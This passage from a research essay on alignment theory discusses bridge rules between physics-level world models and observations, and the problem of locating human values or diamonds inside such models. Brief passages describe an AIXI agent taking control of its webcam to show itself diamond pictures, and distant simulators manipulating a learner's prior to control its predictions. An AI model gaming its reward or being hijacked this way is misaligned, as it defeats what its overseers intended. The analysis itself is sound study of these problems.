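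When the observer's probabilities converge to a simple probability measure μ, a short program can generate them, and the observer can treat the process that program runs as the external world. Müller stresses that this process is not unique, so the argument does not single out one ontology. A Turing machine with a tape and a cellular automaton like Life can produce the same observations, just as physicists can describe spacetime in different coordinates without changing any prediction. He expects some of these descriptions to be more natural or useful than others, but says that defining exactly what this means may remain difficult.

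## Bridge rules: connecting a physical theory to what a learner observes

Suppose the program that predicts a street camera's images were given a perfect simulation of the universe, starting at the Big Bang. It still could not predict its next image from the simulation alone. The simulation contains every camera that has ever existed but does not mark which one produces the program's data. It also represents the world as particles or fields, while the program receives rows of numbers. The bridge rule has to specify a location and how to convert the physical state there into numbers.

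The argument for physics-level models works only if the bridge rule is short enough. Hutter's low estimate covers only the observer's location, and Kosoy and Appel think the whole rule is probably longer than the laws of physics (*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, 2021).

### A theory of everything that predicts nothing

Hutter uses a very short theory to show why the bridge rule has to count towards a theory's length. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) produces a string that contains every finite binary string. If the history of our universe can be recorded as a finite binary string, a few lines of code therefore generate it. By length alone, this theory is far better than the standard model. But it predicts nothing without a bridge rule that states where in the string our universe is, and that rule takes about as many bits as the recording itself.

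A multiverse that contains every computable universe has a milder form of the same defect. To use it, a learner must specify which program generates our universe, and that program is an ordinary physical theory. Describing the multiverse as well as the program makes the total description longer by a constant.

Hutter's remedy is to judge a *complete theory of everything*, which consists of two programs. Program q generates a universe u. Program s takes u as input and outputs the observer's data o, so it contains the observer's location, orientation and powers of perception. Among the pairs that reproduce the record so far, the learner should choose the one that minimises

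$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

For theories that give only probabilities, let Q(u) be the probability of universe u and S(o|u) the probability of observing o in it. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\text{Length}(Q) + \text{Length}(S) - \log P(o), \qquad P(o) = \sum_u S(o \mid u)\, Q(u)$$

This is the two-part code from before, with the model split into a physical theory and a bridge rule.

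Hutter's observer is a video camera, which makes the bridge rule simpler because a physicist's detectors don't need bridge rules of their own. The camera films the detector's display, and the physical theory covers everything that happens between the electron and the display.

The formula does not favour physics by definition, because it applies equally to human-scale models. For example, program q could generate an empty universe while s produced the images from its own facts about cars and pedestrians.

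### The cost of a location

Hutter estimates how many bits a program needs to locate an observer. About 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so if the program sorts them by age, it can pick out the Sun with 75 bits. Picking out the Earth and then one person takes a few more. He says the program could use the observer's coordinates in space and time instead, which would take more bits but still very few, though he gives no figure.

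The observable universe is about 8.8 × 10^26 metres across and 13.8 billion years old. The finest grid that current physics gives any reason to use has cells one Planck length wide (1.6 × 10^-35 metres) and time steps of one Planck time (5.4 × 10^-44 seconds).

| What the address picks out | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun, among all stars so far | 3 × 10^22 | 75 |
| The Earth, among eight planets | 8 | 3 |
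| One person, among those alive | 7 × 10^9 | 33 |
| One Planck-sized cell in the observable universe | 8 × 10^184 | about 615 |
| One Planck time since the Big Bang | 8 × 10^60 | about 200 |

Hutter's route takes 111 bits and the coordinates take roughly 820, which is still only about half a percent of the 160,000 bits he allows for the laws. The coordinates are also more precise than most purposes require, since naming a place to the nearest metre and a time to the nearest second takes only about 330 bits.

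Two things could make the address longer. The universe may be much larger than its observable part, although making it a thousand times wider adds only 30 bits. Quantum theory matters more. If every outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of the universe, as the many-worlds interpretation holds, then the address must also specify the branch, which takes one bit for each fair two-way event that affects the data. Under a theory in which only one outcome happens, the same bit is needed to encode that outcome as noise, in the term −log P(o), so the number of bits these events add does not depend on the interpretation.

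### The cost of decoding

A bridge rule must specify both an address in the physical world and how to convert the physical state there into observations. For a camera, the rule can be shorter than a description of how cameras work. The lens and sensor are made of particles, so the physical theory already covers what they do to the light. The rule only has to read the image data from the camera's memory chip. To do this, it needs the position of the first memory cell, the spacing of the cells, the amount of charge that counts as a 1, the order of the digits and the time between images.

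The bridge rule also has to track the chip as it moves. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so a fixed location would be wrong a moment later. The rule might follow a connected lump of matter from one time step to the next, but it would need an extra clause if someone replaced the chip.

No one has written such a rule down. As a guess, suppose it takes 100 numbers of 40 bits each and 2,000 bytes of code, or 20,000 bits in all, which is an eighth of Hutter's figure for the laws. The guess could easily be ten times too low, because "charge" has to be defined in terms of whatever the physical theory treats as basic. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy called the translation from quantum fields to camera pixels "something monstrous". At 200,000 bits, the rule would be longer than the laws, as she and Appel expect. The laws,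 the address and the rule would total about 360,000 bits, still well under the million assumed for the shorter physics-level model in the earlier crossover example.

Suppose the learner's data are a billion documents written by millions of people. If the bridge rule had to locate each document where its author wrote it, the addresses would take 820 billion bits, or about 100 gigabytes. A document of 6,000 characters might compress to 6,000 bits, so its 820-bit address would add about a seventh to its compressed length.

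But the documents end up on a set of drives, and the addresses of 1,000 separate drives take at most 820,000 bits. Every document also has to pass through the learner's own input memory before the learner can use it, so a rule that reads this memory needs only one address and some decoding, much like the rule for the camera. The text is harder for a physics-level model mainly because the model has to account for the memory's contents through the lives of millions of writers, and a huge number of chance events influenced what they wrote.

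Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners may make many more mistakes than a Solomonoff inductor, which makes only about one extra mistake per bit while learning a rule a kilobyte long. In their example, an agent has to enter an n-digit password and learns only whether each attempt was right. The number of bits needed to describe the password is proportional to n, but the number of attempts needed to find it grows exponentially with n. The bound on an ideal predictor's mistakes is therefore a poor estimate of how long a real agent needs to discover its bridge rule.

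### Bridge hypotheses

A learner has to learn its bridge rule together with the physical laws. Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, treats candidate rules as *bridge hypotheses*, which the learner can revise with new evidence. He finds them "extremely awkward", partly because a learner that separates them from physical hypotheses may penalise complexity too much in one kind and too little in the other.

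Suppose a camera films a screen running the Game of Life, and on every tenth tick the picture appears in negative. One hypothesis combines the ordinary rules of Life with a bridge rule that says the screen inverts every tenth picture. Another has a simpler bridge rule, with no inversion, but more complicated laws under which the cells themselves swap live for empty on every tenth tick and then swap back. Both hypotheses predict the same images and have nearly the same total length, but they differ on what the cells are doing. A learner that counted each bit of the bridge rule twice would choose the more complicated laws.

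Bensinger also worries that a framework for bridge hypotheses might work for one kind of brain but fail when the learner changes, for example by extending its visual cortex onto new hardware.

These difficulties are part of a larger problem, which *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) defines as building a predictor that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it reasons about. Bensinger calls a predictor *Cartesian* if it assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment, and his standard example is Solomonoff induction. Every hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture is a computable program that outputs observations. The predictor is the mixture, which is not computable, so none of the hypotheses contains it.

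The boundary matters most when something threatens the hardware. In a reply to a reader, Bensinger points out that a complete bridge hypothesis for an agent that can die has to specify which physical states produce no data. The agent can never confirm this part from experience, because it cannot update after the data stop. A hypothesis without that part is shorter and fits the past equally well, so a simplicity prior favours it. As a heavy weight falls towards the computer, the predictor could forecast the fall correctly and still expect to keep receiving images.

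*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about learning by imitation, briefly defends the boundary. If the computer's walls never break while it is running, a model of the outside world that assumes they hold is as true as a model of the whole world. The learner can use that model without having to fit inside the world it describes. This argument seems right for a camera on a pole that no one touches, but it does not help with decisions that affect whether the walls hold.

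Bensinger doubts that a learner could do without bridge hypotheses, even if it were purely physical and understood itself completely. An agent learns by using its perceptions to update its expectations, so one that could not connect the two would collect data without learning from it. He argues that living in one physical world does not mean an agent needs only one kind of hypothesis, just as living on one Earth does not make one leg best for walking. The only exception he can think of is *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses a complete policy in advance instead of revising hypotheses, but he says he does not understand it well enough to judge. A designer could also fix the bridging laws in advance, as in a thought experiment about an agent in a universe of atoms, but then the agent could not correct them if the designer had the physics wrong.

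### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel try to remove the boundary between an agent and its environment. They want hypotheses that describe the universe without taking any observer's point of view, and an agent that locates itself within the universe described.

In one thought experiment, someone throws a towel over a Cartesian learner's camera, and every pixel turns black. The learner has to consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. Its original hypothesis already includes a bridge rule that defines the pixels, so adding this exception takes few bits. If it takes 20, the altered hypothesis has about a millionth of the original's weight, and no data from before the first towel can reduce that ratio. To a physicist, one camera going dark is a complicated event involving a vast number of particles, and a law that mentioned it would be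 absurdly contrived. The learner's prior therefore gives its own viewpoint a special role in the universe.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the output of every computer program. Each hypothesis can describe the universe in its own ontology. The agent also knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action.

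In Filan's interview, Kosoy gives an example of how the agent uses this knowledge. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent first supposes that its program, given a red room as input, outputs "raise the left hand", and then supposes that it outputs "raise the right hand" instead. If the physical universe would differ between the two cases, the universe must be running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. If the universe would be the same, the hypothesis gives no assurance that the agent will see one.

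The mathematical tool for this is the *bridge transform*, which takes a hypothesis and works out which programs its universe runs. Consider a single program that outputs 0 or 1. Let φ₀ and φ₁ be the probabilities of the physical states in each case, and let d(φ₀, φ₁) be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Kosoy and Appel prove that

$$P(\text{the universe is not running the program}) \le 1 - d(\varphi_0, \varphi_1)$$

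Suppose the only physical fact is whether a lamp is lit, and the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if the output is 1. Then d is 0.7, and the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.3.

If the agent used ordinary probabilities for this, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running, as Kosoy explains in the comments. So the agent has to be uncertain about a program's output without assigning a probability to each answer. *Infra-Bayesianism* represents this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst case over the set is best.

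Nobody has to write a rule for pixels, and the agent's source code takes the place of an address locating it in the universe. The number of copies of the agent also stops mattering. Hutter's program s has to pick out one observer, whereas a physicalist agent considers only whether the universe runs its program on a given input. Kosoy thinks the number of copies is not well defined. If two servers in one room count as two copies, she asks whether one computer that performs every step twice to guard against errors does too.

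Kosoy told Filan that the prior should allow every possible way that physical states could depend on the outputs of programs, and that evidence should narrow these down. This removes the need for a hand-made bridge rule, but the hypothesis may still need some of the bits that the rule would have used, because it has to specify how physical states depend on those outputs. For a robot with a camera, this includes a great deal about the robot.

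The theory also implies that an agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a finer description of the universe might always reveal more programs. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it makes no sense for it to want a program not to run. Its preferences must therefore obey a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs can never make things worse. The destruction of the universe is then the worst outcome, and adding another world can never be bad, however much suffering it contains. In a later review, Kosoy called the conflict between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the theory her best guess about naturalized induction.

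### A separate prior for the bridge rule

Kosoy has also suggested a smaller change that keeps bridge rules but gives them their own prior. It is a response to a possible attack on learners with simplicity priors.

Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws could simulate the data that a learner in our universe receives, and write the results somewhere that is very easy to describe in their physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. The learner would then have to compare the hypothesis that its data come from a camera on Earth, which needs a long bridge rule, with the hypothesis that they come from those electrons, which needs a short one. If the second hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, it gets 2^100 times the weight. The beings could then change the simulated data at a moment of their choosing, and so control what the learner predicts when it matters most.

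In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy proposed to build the prior in four steps:

1. Draw a program h from Solomonoff's prior.
2. Draw a number n from a simple distribution that often gives very large values.
3. Draw at random a finite automaton with n states. This is a machine that reads digits one at a time and remembers only which of its n states it is in.
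4. Feed the output of h to the automaton, and use the automaton's output as the prediction.

The program h represents physics and should be short, but running it may take enormous computation. The automaton represents the bridge rule, which may take many bits to describe but should be easy to run. Because every hypothesis gets a large random automaton, Kosoy expects a simulation to gain nothing from having a simple bridge rule.

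Another participant in the discussion worried that a hypothesis could now avoid the penalty for a complex program by having its physics run every possible program and using the lightly penalized automaton to select one. Kosoy replied that such an automaton would be very improbable. Selecting a program of n bits takes roughly n particular states, and a random automaton with m states contains them with a probability of about m^(−n). For a 1,000-bit program and a million states, that is about 2^(−20,000), compared with 2^(−1,000) for drawing the program directly from Solomonoff's prior.

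The reply is convincing, but the same arithmetic casts doubt on the proposal. A real bridge rule also needs particular states. If the camera's rule needs 1,000 of them and the electrons' rule needs ten, the formula still makes the electrons' rule far more probable. Kosoy thought a theorem about the prior should be possible, but any such theorem would have to address this problem.

An automaton is also very bad at finding a location. A program can count to a position with an 820-bit address using an 820-bit counter, but an automaton without a counter needs a separate state for every step, or about 2^820 states. So the address would have to be part of h, and the automaton could do only the decoding.

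### Whether the bridge rule brings back human-scale concepts

A bridge rule describes something people have a word for, such as a camera. It might therefore seem that a physics-level model has to contain human-scale concepts, and that someone looking for human values could start with those concepts.

Hutter's shortest address relies on such concepts. A program can number the people on Earth only if it can recognise a person in a list of particle positions, and his 33 bits leave out the length of the definition of a person. Coordinates need no such definition and take about 700 bits more, the length of 90 characters of text. It is hard to believe that anyone could define a person in terms of particles that briefly. So the shortest rule for a single learner probably uses coordinates and refers to positions and charges in one chip, without any general concept of a camera.

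Scattered data could change this. Suppose a learner's bridge rule had to locate the place where each of a billion documents was written, and that defining "a person writing" cut each address from 820 bits to 100. The definition would save 720 billion bits, enough to offset even an extremely long definition, so the shortest bridge rule would contain a human-scale concept. But if all the learner's documents pass through one input memory, a much shorter rule is available that doesn't refer to writers.

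Even a definition of a writer would only have to distinguish writing from other events, without including what writers value. If two people with opposite aims type the same sentence, they supply the same data, and the bridge rule can treat them identically. Their aims influence what they type, but a physics-level model accounts for that influence by simulating the particles in their brains, and the bridge rule only extracts the resulting text.

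The best case for finding values in the bridge rule is a learner whose data are the states of a human brain. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2017) argues that sensory signals do not fully describe a person's experience, because damage to the visual cortex changes the experience while the signals from the eyes stay the same. He replaces these signals with states of the whole brain, detailed enough to represent its pleasure and suffering. A bridge rule for such a learner would extract data that contain information about what the person cares about, but it would not label that information. Leuenberger uses a separate utility function, which he leaves undefined, to turn a brain state into an amount of pleasure minus suffering.

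Kosoy and Appel reach a similar view by starting from an agent's goals. They consider an agent that wants paperclips but models the world as quantum fields, and they regard the map from fields to paperclips as another bridge rule, with all the problems of the bridge rule for observations. As in the towel example, once a hypothesis contains a definition of a paperclip, it takes only a few more bits to add a law under which the constants of physics change when every paperclip is red.

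## Locating human values inside a physics-level model

Suppose the street camera's program has a physics-level model that predicts the images as well as any model could. The pedestrians' wants affect where they walk, so the model has to get those effects right. But someone who opens the program to learn what the pedestrians want, hoping to build a machine that helps them, will find a long list of particle positions.

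*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulated people have values in the same way that physical people do, so the model can predict any observation that depends on those values. But the model does not identify which features of the molecules are the values. The missing information is the *embedding*, which is how parts of a lower-level model realise a high-level thing. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains every tree, but the list of molecules does not show where a tree ends and the soil begins.

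Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone cannot define human values. Anyone who wants to use those values as a machine's goal must also specify how they are embedded in the model, and he thinks this is harder than learning a model that contains them.

### Pointer cost

Kolmogorov complexity measures the missing information. Let M be the world model's program, and let V be a program that reads a state of the modelled world and returns what the people in it value. The *pointer cost* is K(V|M), the length of the shortest program that outputs V when given M.

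In a human-scale model with a million variables, one of them might already represent what a pedestrian wants. V then needs little more than that variable's index, which takes about 20 bits to specify. In a physics-level model, V has to define which arrangements of particles are people and which features of their brains are wants.

One way to describe V is to describe M first and then V with M's help, so for some small constant c,

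$$K(V) \le K(M) + K(V \mid M) + c$$

Rearranging gives a minimum pointer length of K(V) − K(M) − c. Suppose V would take 10^7 bits to write from scratch (an invented figure), and M consists of the laws, address and bridge rule that came to about 360,000 bits. The pointer must then be at least 9.6 million bits long. A shorter statement of the laws would raise this minimum, because M would contain less information that V could use. The camera's record contains more information about these particular people, so a pointer that could also use the record might be shorter.

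The pointer's length also has a maximum, because a pointer can consist of a complete human-scale model, a translation from particles into that model's units, and the number of the right variable. So some of the bits that a physics-level model saves by leaving out facts about people may be needed again to locate their values.

Better prediction need not shorten the pointer that locates human values in the model, because the quantity the learner minimises, L(H) + L(D|H), does not include the pointer's length. Replacing the human-scale model with physics could improve every prediction while lengthening the pointer from 20 bits to millions. Prediction does affect whether the model represents values at all. A crude model that treats pedestrians as drifting rectangles has no state that corresponds to a want, and a learner may have to represent wants in some form to predict where people turn.

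### Gliders and computers

In the Game of Life, one can write a pointer out in full. Let M be the rules for cells, and suppose someone wants to count gliders. A glider cycles through four shapes and can travel in four directions, so it can appear as 16 patterns, each of which fits in a three-by-three square. A detector can slide over the grid and count a glider wherever a square matches one of the patterns and has two rings of empty cells around it. The rings prevent anything outside from affecting the glider on the next tick.

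Storing all 16 patterns takes 16 × 9 = 144 bits, but a detector that uses M's rules can be shorter. It can store one pattern in nine bits, apply the rules three times to get the other shapes, and rotate each shape to get all four directions, so the whole pointer is a few lines of code.

No such detector exists for a computer running a given program. People have built computers inside Life, and these can be any size and use any kind of signal. One design might represent a 1 by a glider and a 0 by the absence of a glider. A detector therefore needs a rule for which encodings count. If every encoding counts, it will find the program in almost any busy region, because a contrived enough encoding can translate the region's history into the program's steps. A detector limited to listed encodings will miss unfamiliar designs. No procedure can determine in every case whether an unfamiliar machine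 would always give the same outputs as the program.

Human values seem more like the program than the glider, since two people can want the same thing even though their brains differ in every cell. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) treats it separately from simpler cases in which one description reduces neatly to another.

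Even gliders have unclear boundaries. The detector stops counting a glider that passes close to debris, although the glider may continue unharmed. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* considers a glider that starts to fall apart after hitting debris, then recovers when it hits a second piece. In another case, the collision destroys the glider, but a new one immediately appears nearby, moving in the same direction. The rules predict every cell in both cases, but they don't settle whether it was the same glider throughout.

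### The diamond maximiser

Human values are difficult partly because they are complicated. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, proposes a problem without that complication. The task is to describe an agent that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given a computer of practically unlimited size. The agent's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as a carbon atom, however many neutrons it has.

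The definition takes a few lines, but Yudkowsky considered the problem extremely hard. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why, starting from AIXI. AIXI is Hutter's design for an agent that predicts much as Solomonoff induction does and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its hypotheses are programs, and only their inputs and outputs have an agreed meaning. If AIXI has a webcam, a program's output is a prediction of the webcam's data, but the program's intermediate steps can represent anything in any format.

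One program might simulate atoms, another might simulate fields, and a third might simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. Counting our world's diamonds from the third program would mean finding the civilisation and decoding its thoughts, which would work only if it had already counted them. A detector written for one program is useless for the others, so an agent that uses the whole mixture needs either a separate detector for each important program or a general method for finding diamonds. No such method is known for arbitrary programs.

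A goal that refers only to the data avoids the search but gives the wrong result. If AIXI's goal were to see pictures of diamonds, it could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

Arbital distinguishes not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of from not knowing how the agent's model represents diamonds. A complete theory of physics would resolve only the first problem.

### An agent restricted to atoms

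One response is to restrict the agent to hypotheses about universes made of classical atoms, which have no parts. Suppose every hypothesis represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four type-6 objects. The designer also supplies the bridge rule, which specifies which simulated light reaches the agent's webcam.

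The plan fails when the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus or a quantum field, but classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data is therefore a universe with a giant atomic computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent would choose its actions for their effect on the amount of diamond outside that computer, in a universe that does not exist, and it is not obvious what those actions would do in our universe.

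This resembles the argument for the invariance theorem, in which any general-purpose machine can imitate any other with a fixed number of extra bits. Restricting the hypotheses to atoms lengthens the description of quantum physics by roughly the number of bits needed to specify a computer, and with a long enough record, better predictions outweigh the extra length. Programmers who required a model to use their own chemistry software could have the same problem. The best starting state might contain a computer that predicts the data in some other way, and the molecules they hoped to read would be parts of that computer.

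Arbital also explains the failure in terms of what the agent values. An agent that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens in them. The atomic agent in effect values only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms. A designer today would include quantum fields, but physicists have known about those for less than a century and may yet discover something more fundamental.

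### Rebinding a goal

A sensible agent that learned about nuclei would decide that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding*. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a modest formula for it that works for very small models. Arbital overlooks this formula when it says that nobody has even a candidate.

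De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a table of probabilities that converts each new state into old states, and a second table that converts them back. With a good pair of tables, one can translate a state from either model into the other, take a step there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same result as taking the step in the original model.

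He measures each mismatch by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the extra cost of encoding outcomes with a code designed for the wrong probabilities. A computer then searches for the tables with the lowest total. The best result from ten runs, with probabilities rounded, translates goals like this:

| New square | Old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
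|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged. The last column applies the same table to a different goal and gives the middle square half the value of the second, although nobody chose that value. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the two models nearly match, which is reasonable for corridors of four and five squares but much less so for a model of pedestrians and a model of particles.

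Rebinding can require decisions about value that we can't make just by comparing models. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Yudkowsky's definition counts it as carbon, but a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons wouldn't specify whether it counts. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some parts of a human mind and lack others.

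Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y inherits the value of X. A person who valued warmth and then learned that heat is disordered motion should go on valuing it. The rule is less clear if the person had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, since the two are physically different. Applying it also requires first identifying Y, which is the hard part in a physics-level model.

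Some things that people value may not exist. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that values depend on *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe directly, such as other people's happiness. These variables belong to the person's model of the world, which may be wrong. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to what they value. A machine could use the person's model instead, but its predictions would then be worse. A physics-level model contains the person's brain, so a pointer could still find the belief in ghosts, but that would not determine what would satisfy the value.

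### Languages with visible categories

AIXI's programs are hard to search because they can have any structure. Arbital therefore suggests a *transparent prior*, which allows only hypotheses written in a language that people know how to inspect. The language might describe objects, their causes and the categories they belong to. The hope is that the best hypothesis would already contain a category for diamond, such as category 803,844.

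One such language is the *dynamic Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which variables affect which others over time. Someone can follow the arrows to find the cause of an image. But a large network can simulate another program that does the predicting, and the network's visible variables would then have no more to do with diamonds than the parts of the giant atomic computer do.

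Someone also has to pick the right category out of 803,844 or more. One method is to search the model for whatever fits a description, such as "things that bond to four others of their own kind in a tetrahedron", and to repeat the search whenever the model changes. Hibbard (2011) tries this on a toy agent in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent's goal describes a variable that it cannot observe directly, and Hibbard proves that the agent will not manipulate its own observations. The description is a prior assumption about the environment, because the agent can pursue the goal only if something in its learned model matches the description.

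Another idea is to give the agent a map of the world with several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane's shape and about atoms when choosing its alloy. If an agent did the same, its goal could refer to the level at which diamonds or people appear, and new physics would mostly change the levels below. According to Arbital, nobody has worked out how to do probability theory with such maps, even for an agent with infinite computing power. The lower levels would have to stay mostly blank, since filling them in would mean simulating every atom.

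A simplicity prior creates a further problem. If the atoms already determine what the wings do, a separate description of wings makes the model longer without improving any prediction, so an ideal learner that penalizes only length would drop it.

### Pointing at causes

Arbital also suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. ARC works through a similar idea in the Game of Life. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its cell is live. Each fires on 0.1% of ticks, so if they were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 ticks later in 0.0001% of cases. This happens in 0.01% of cases, a hundred times as often. Scientists who see only the sensor readings suspect that some object travels from A to B, and they train a model to predict the readings. The model might fill a grid at random, with 10% of the cells live, and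 apply the rules of Life.

The next step is to look inside the model for why the pattern is so common. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so it takes 100 ticks to get from A to B. ARC estimates a 0.004% chance that a suitable glider appears at a given place in the starting grid. This fits a simple count, since four of the 16 glider patterns travel in the right direction and each needs five live cells, which has a probability of 0.1^5. If most of these gliders meet no debris, they account for a large part of the excess. To decide whether a glider caused a new pair of readings, one checks whether a suitable glider appeared in that starting grid and went from A to B without meeting debris.

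The pointer is attractive because it describes only the readings and a general method of searching for explanations. It does not need to define a glider in terms of cells, so in principle it could work in any ontology. This is the purpose of ARC's wider research on *eliciting latent knowledge*. According to ARC, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

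The explanation includes how gliders usually arise, though, so the method would probably reject one that came from a *glider gun*, a pattern that emits gliders. ARC hoped to fix this by looking for the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, but was unsure whether it would work. The method would also not count an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry as a strawberry, because a copying machine, rather than the usual history of strawberries, explains its properties. ARC came to see this as correct, reasoning that a person who asks for transport does not want to be killed and replaced by a copy. Someone who thinks the copy is just as good would want a different pointer.

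It is also unclear which readings a search for human values should try to explain. What people say they want, what they choose and how pleased they look are usually correlated. Their wants are one common cause of this, but so are politeness and habit. Beings who might simulate a learner's data to control its predictions could also try to become the most probable cause of everything the learner sees.

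### Asking people

A description or a cause may match several things in the model, in which case Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant. But the agent must first find its programmers in the model, and if its goal defines them as objects made of carbon atoms, a change of ontology can make them as hard to find as the diamonds.

A commenter on the article objects that the agent must have learned what a programmer is from its perceptions, and could use the same method again after its physics changed. The commenter attributes the problem to the diamond example, which encourages people to write a world model by hand and define diamond inside it. This is a fair criticism of the atomic agent, but it moves the problem to the learning method, which still has to distinguish a thing from the evidence for it.

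Wentworth shows how learning people's values from their rankings can go wrong. In his example, a machine shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The pictures of one world don't show a genocide taking place in a remote country, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The machine may conclude that people mainly want to keep mass graves out of the news. Inferring values from behavior has a similar problem, because someone can value the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

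The number of questions matters too. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so identifying one of 2^20 equally likely pointers takes at least 20 answers. Fully specifying a 10^7-bit pointer this way would take ten million answers, or more than three years of answering one question every ten seconds without sleep. A short interview cannot supply that many bits, although people can give richer answers than yes or no, and a good method might get most of the bits from other data.

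### Models that people can read

Some proposals from 2025 would restrict the learner to models that people can understand. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, suggests measuring description length in a language people can read, such as Python. If the shortest model uses a different language that suits it better, it must first include a definition of that language in Python. Ruthenis expects the shortest such definition to proceed in small steps that a person could follow. A neural network would be a long definition, because each parameter adds to the length.

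*One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a related practical system that learns world models as computer code so that people can read, edit and check them. The learned code was accurate enough for identifying better strategies for reaching a goal.

A program can be readable without any part of it representing a person. Hutter's ten-page program for physics would be readable in Python, and the argument for physics-level models assumes a plain language like Python. Ruthenis argues that the shortest lossless description of natural data is a hierarchy that describes organs in terms of tissues and tissues in terms of cells, and states each piece of information once. But if the laws of physics already imply what tissues do, the shortest description could leave out the upper levels. Ruthenis therefore needs to show either that the hierarchy is shorter than a description using physics alone, or that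 the learner has a reason other than length to include it.

The research agenda also lists unsolved problems. A glider occupies different cells at different times, so no fixed set of cells represents it. A learner must already know what a glider is to recognise one in a new place, but it can learn that only from examples it has recognised.

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, also from 2025, claims that by default people care only about variables they could easily understand or influence. The learner would begin with a model made only of the most comprehensible variables, such as those that change slowly and smoothly. It would then build a series of models from less comprehensible variables, each predicting better than the last. Images of diamonds and the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds would appear early, individual atoms later, and quantum entanglement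 between atoms last. Anyone looking for diamonds would only have to search the early models, where the pointer should be short.

The post acknowledges that defining comprehensibility precisely will not be trivial. Values that concern other minds are a harder test. The post's example of something hard to comprehend is a chess player's decision process, which it contrasts with the easily understood movements of the pieces. Yet people care about what others feel as well as how they look. The post argues that complicated values grow out of simpler ones, so concern for feelings might have grown out of concern for faces and cries. Even if the early models contained faces, someone would still have to locate feelings in a later model.

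### Whether physics only makes the search longer

Wentworth argues that the kind of model makes no difference in principle. Any model that predicts the world in general well enough has to predict people, so their values are somewhere inside it, and the main problem is to find them. If so, finding them in a physics-level model would take longer but would be the same kind of problem.

A human-scale model needs a pointer too. Its variables do not come with names, and *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the variables in learned models have no direct mapping to meaningful physical quantities. Wentworth adds that nobody knows what type of mathematical object human values are, so people might not recognise them even if they were somewhere convenient in the model.

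His argument depends on the model being good at predicting the world in general. A pedestrian's hopes for a grandchild may never affect the images from the street camera, so a human-scale model could predict those images very well without representing the hopes. A physics-level model simulates whole brains, so the hopes would be present at least among the possibilities it considers. Human values are therefore more certain to be in a physics-level model than in a human-scale one, though they are harder to locate there.

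The length of the search also matters in practice, because a longer search can be infeasible even if it is the same kind of search as a shorter one. People can compare a variable that seems to mean "wants to cross the road" with what they see in the street, but they cannot inspect a function of the positions of some 10^28 atoms that way. They can only test its outputs, and two such functions could agree on every test and differ in the situations that matter most.

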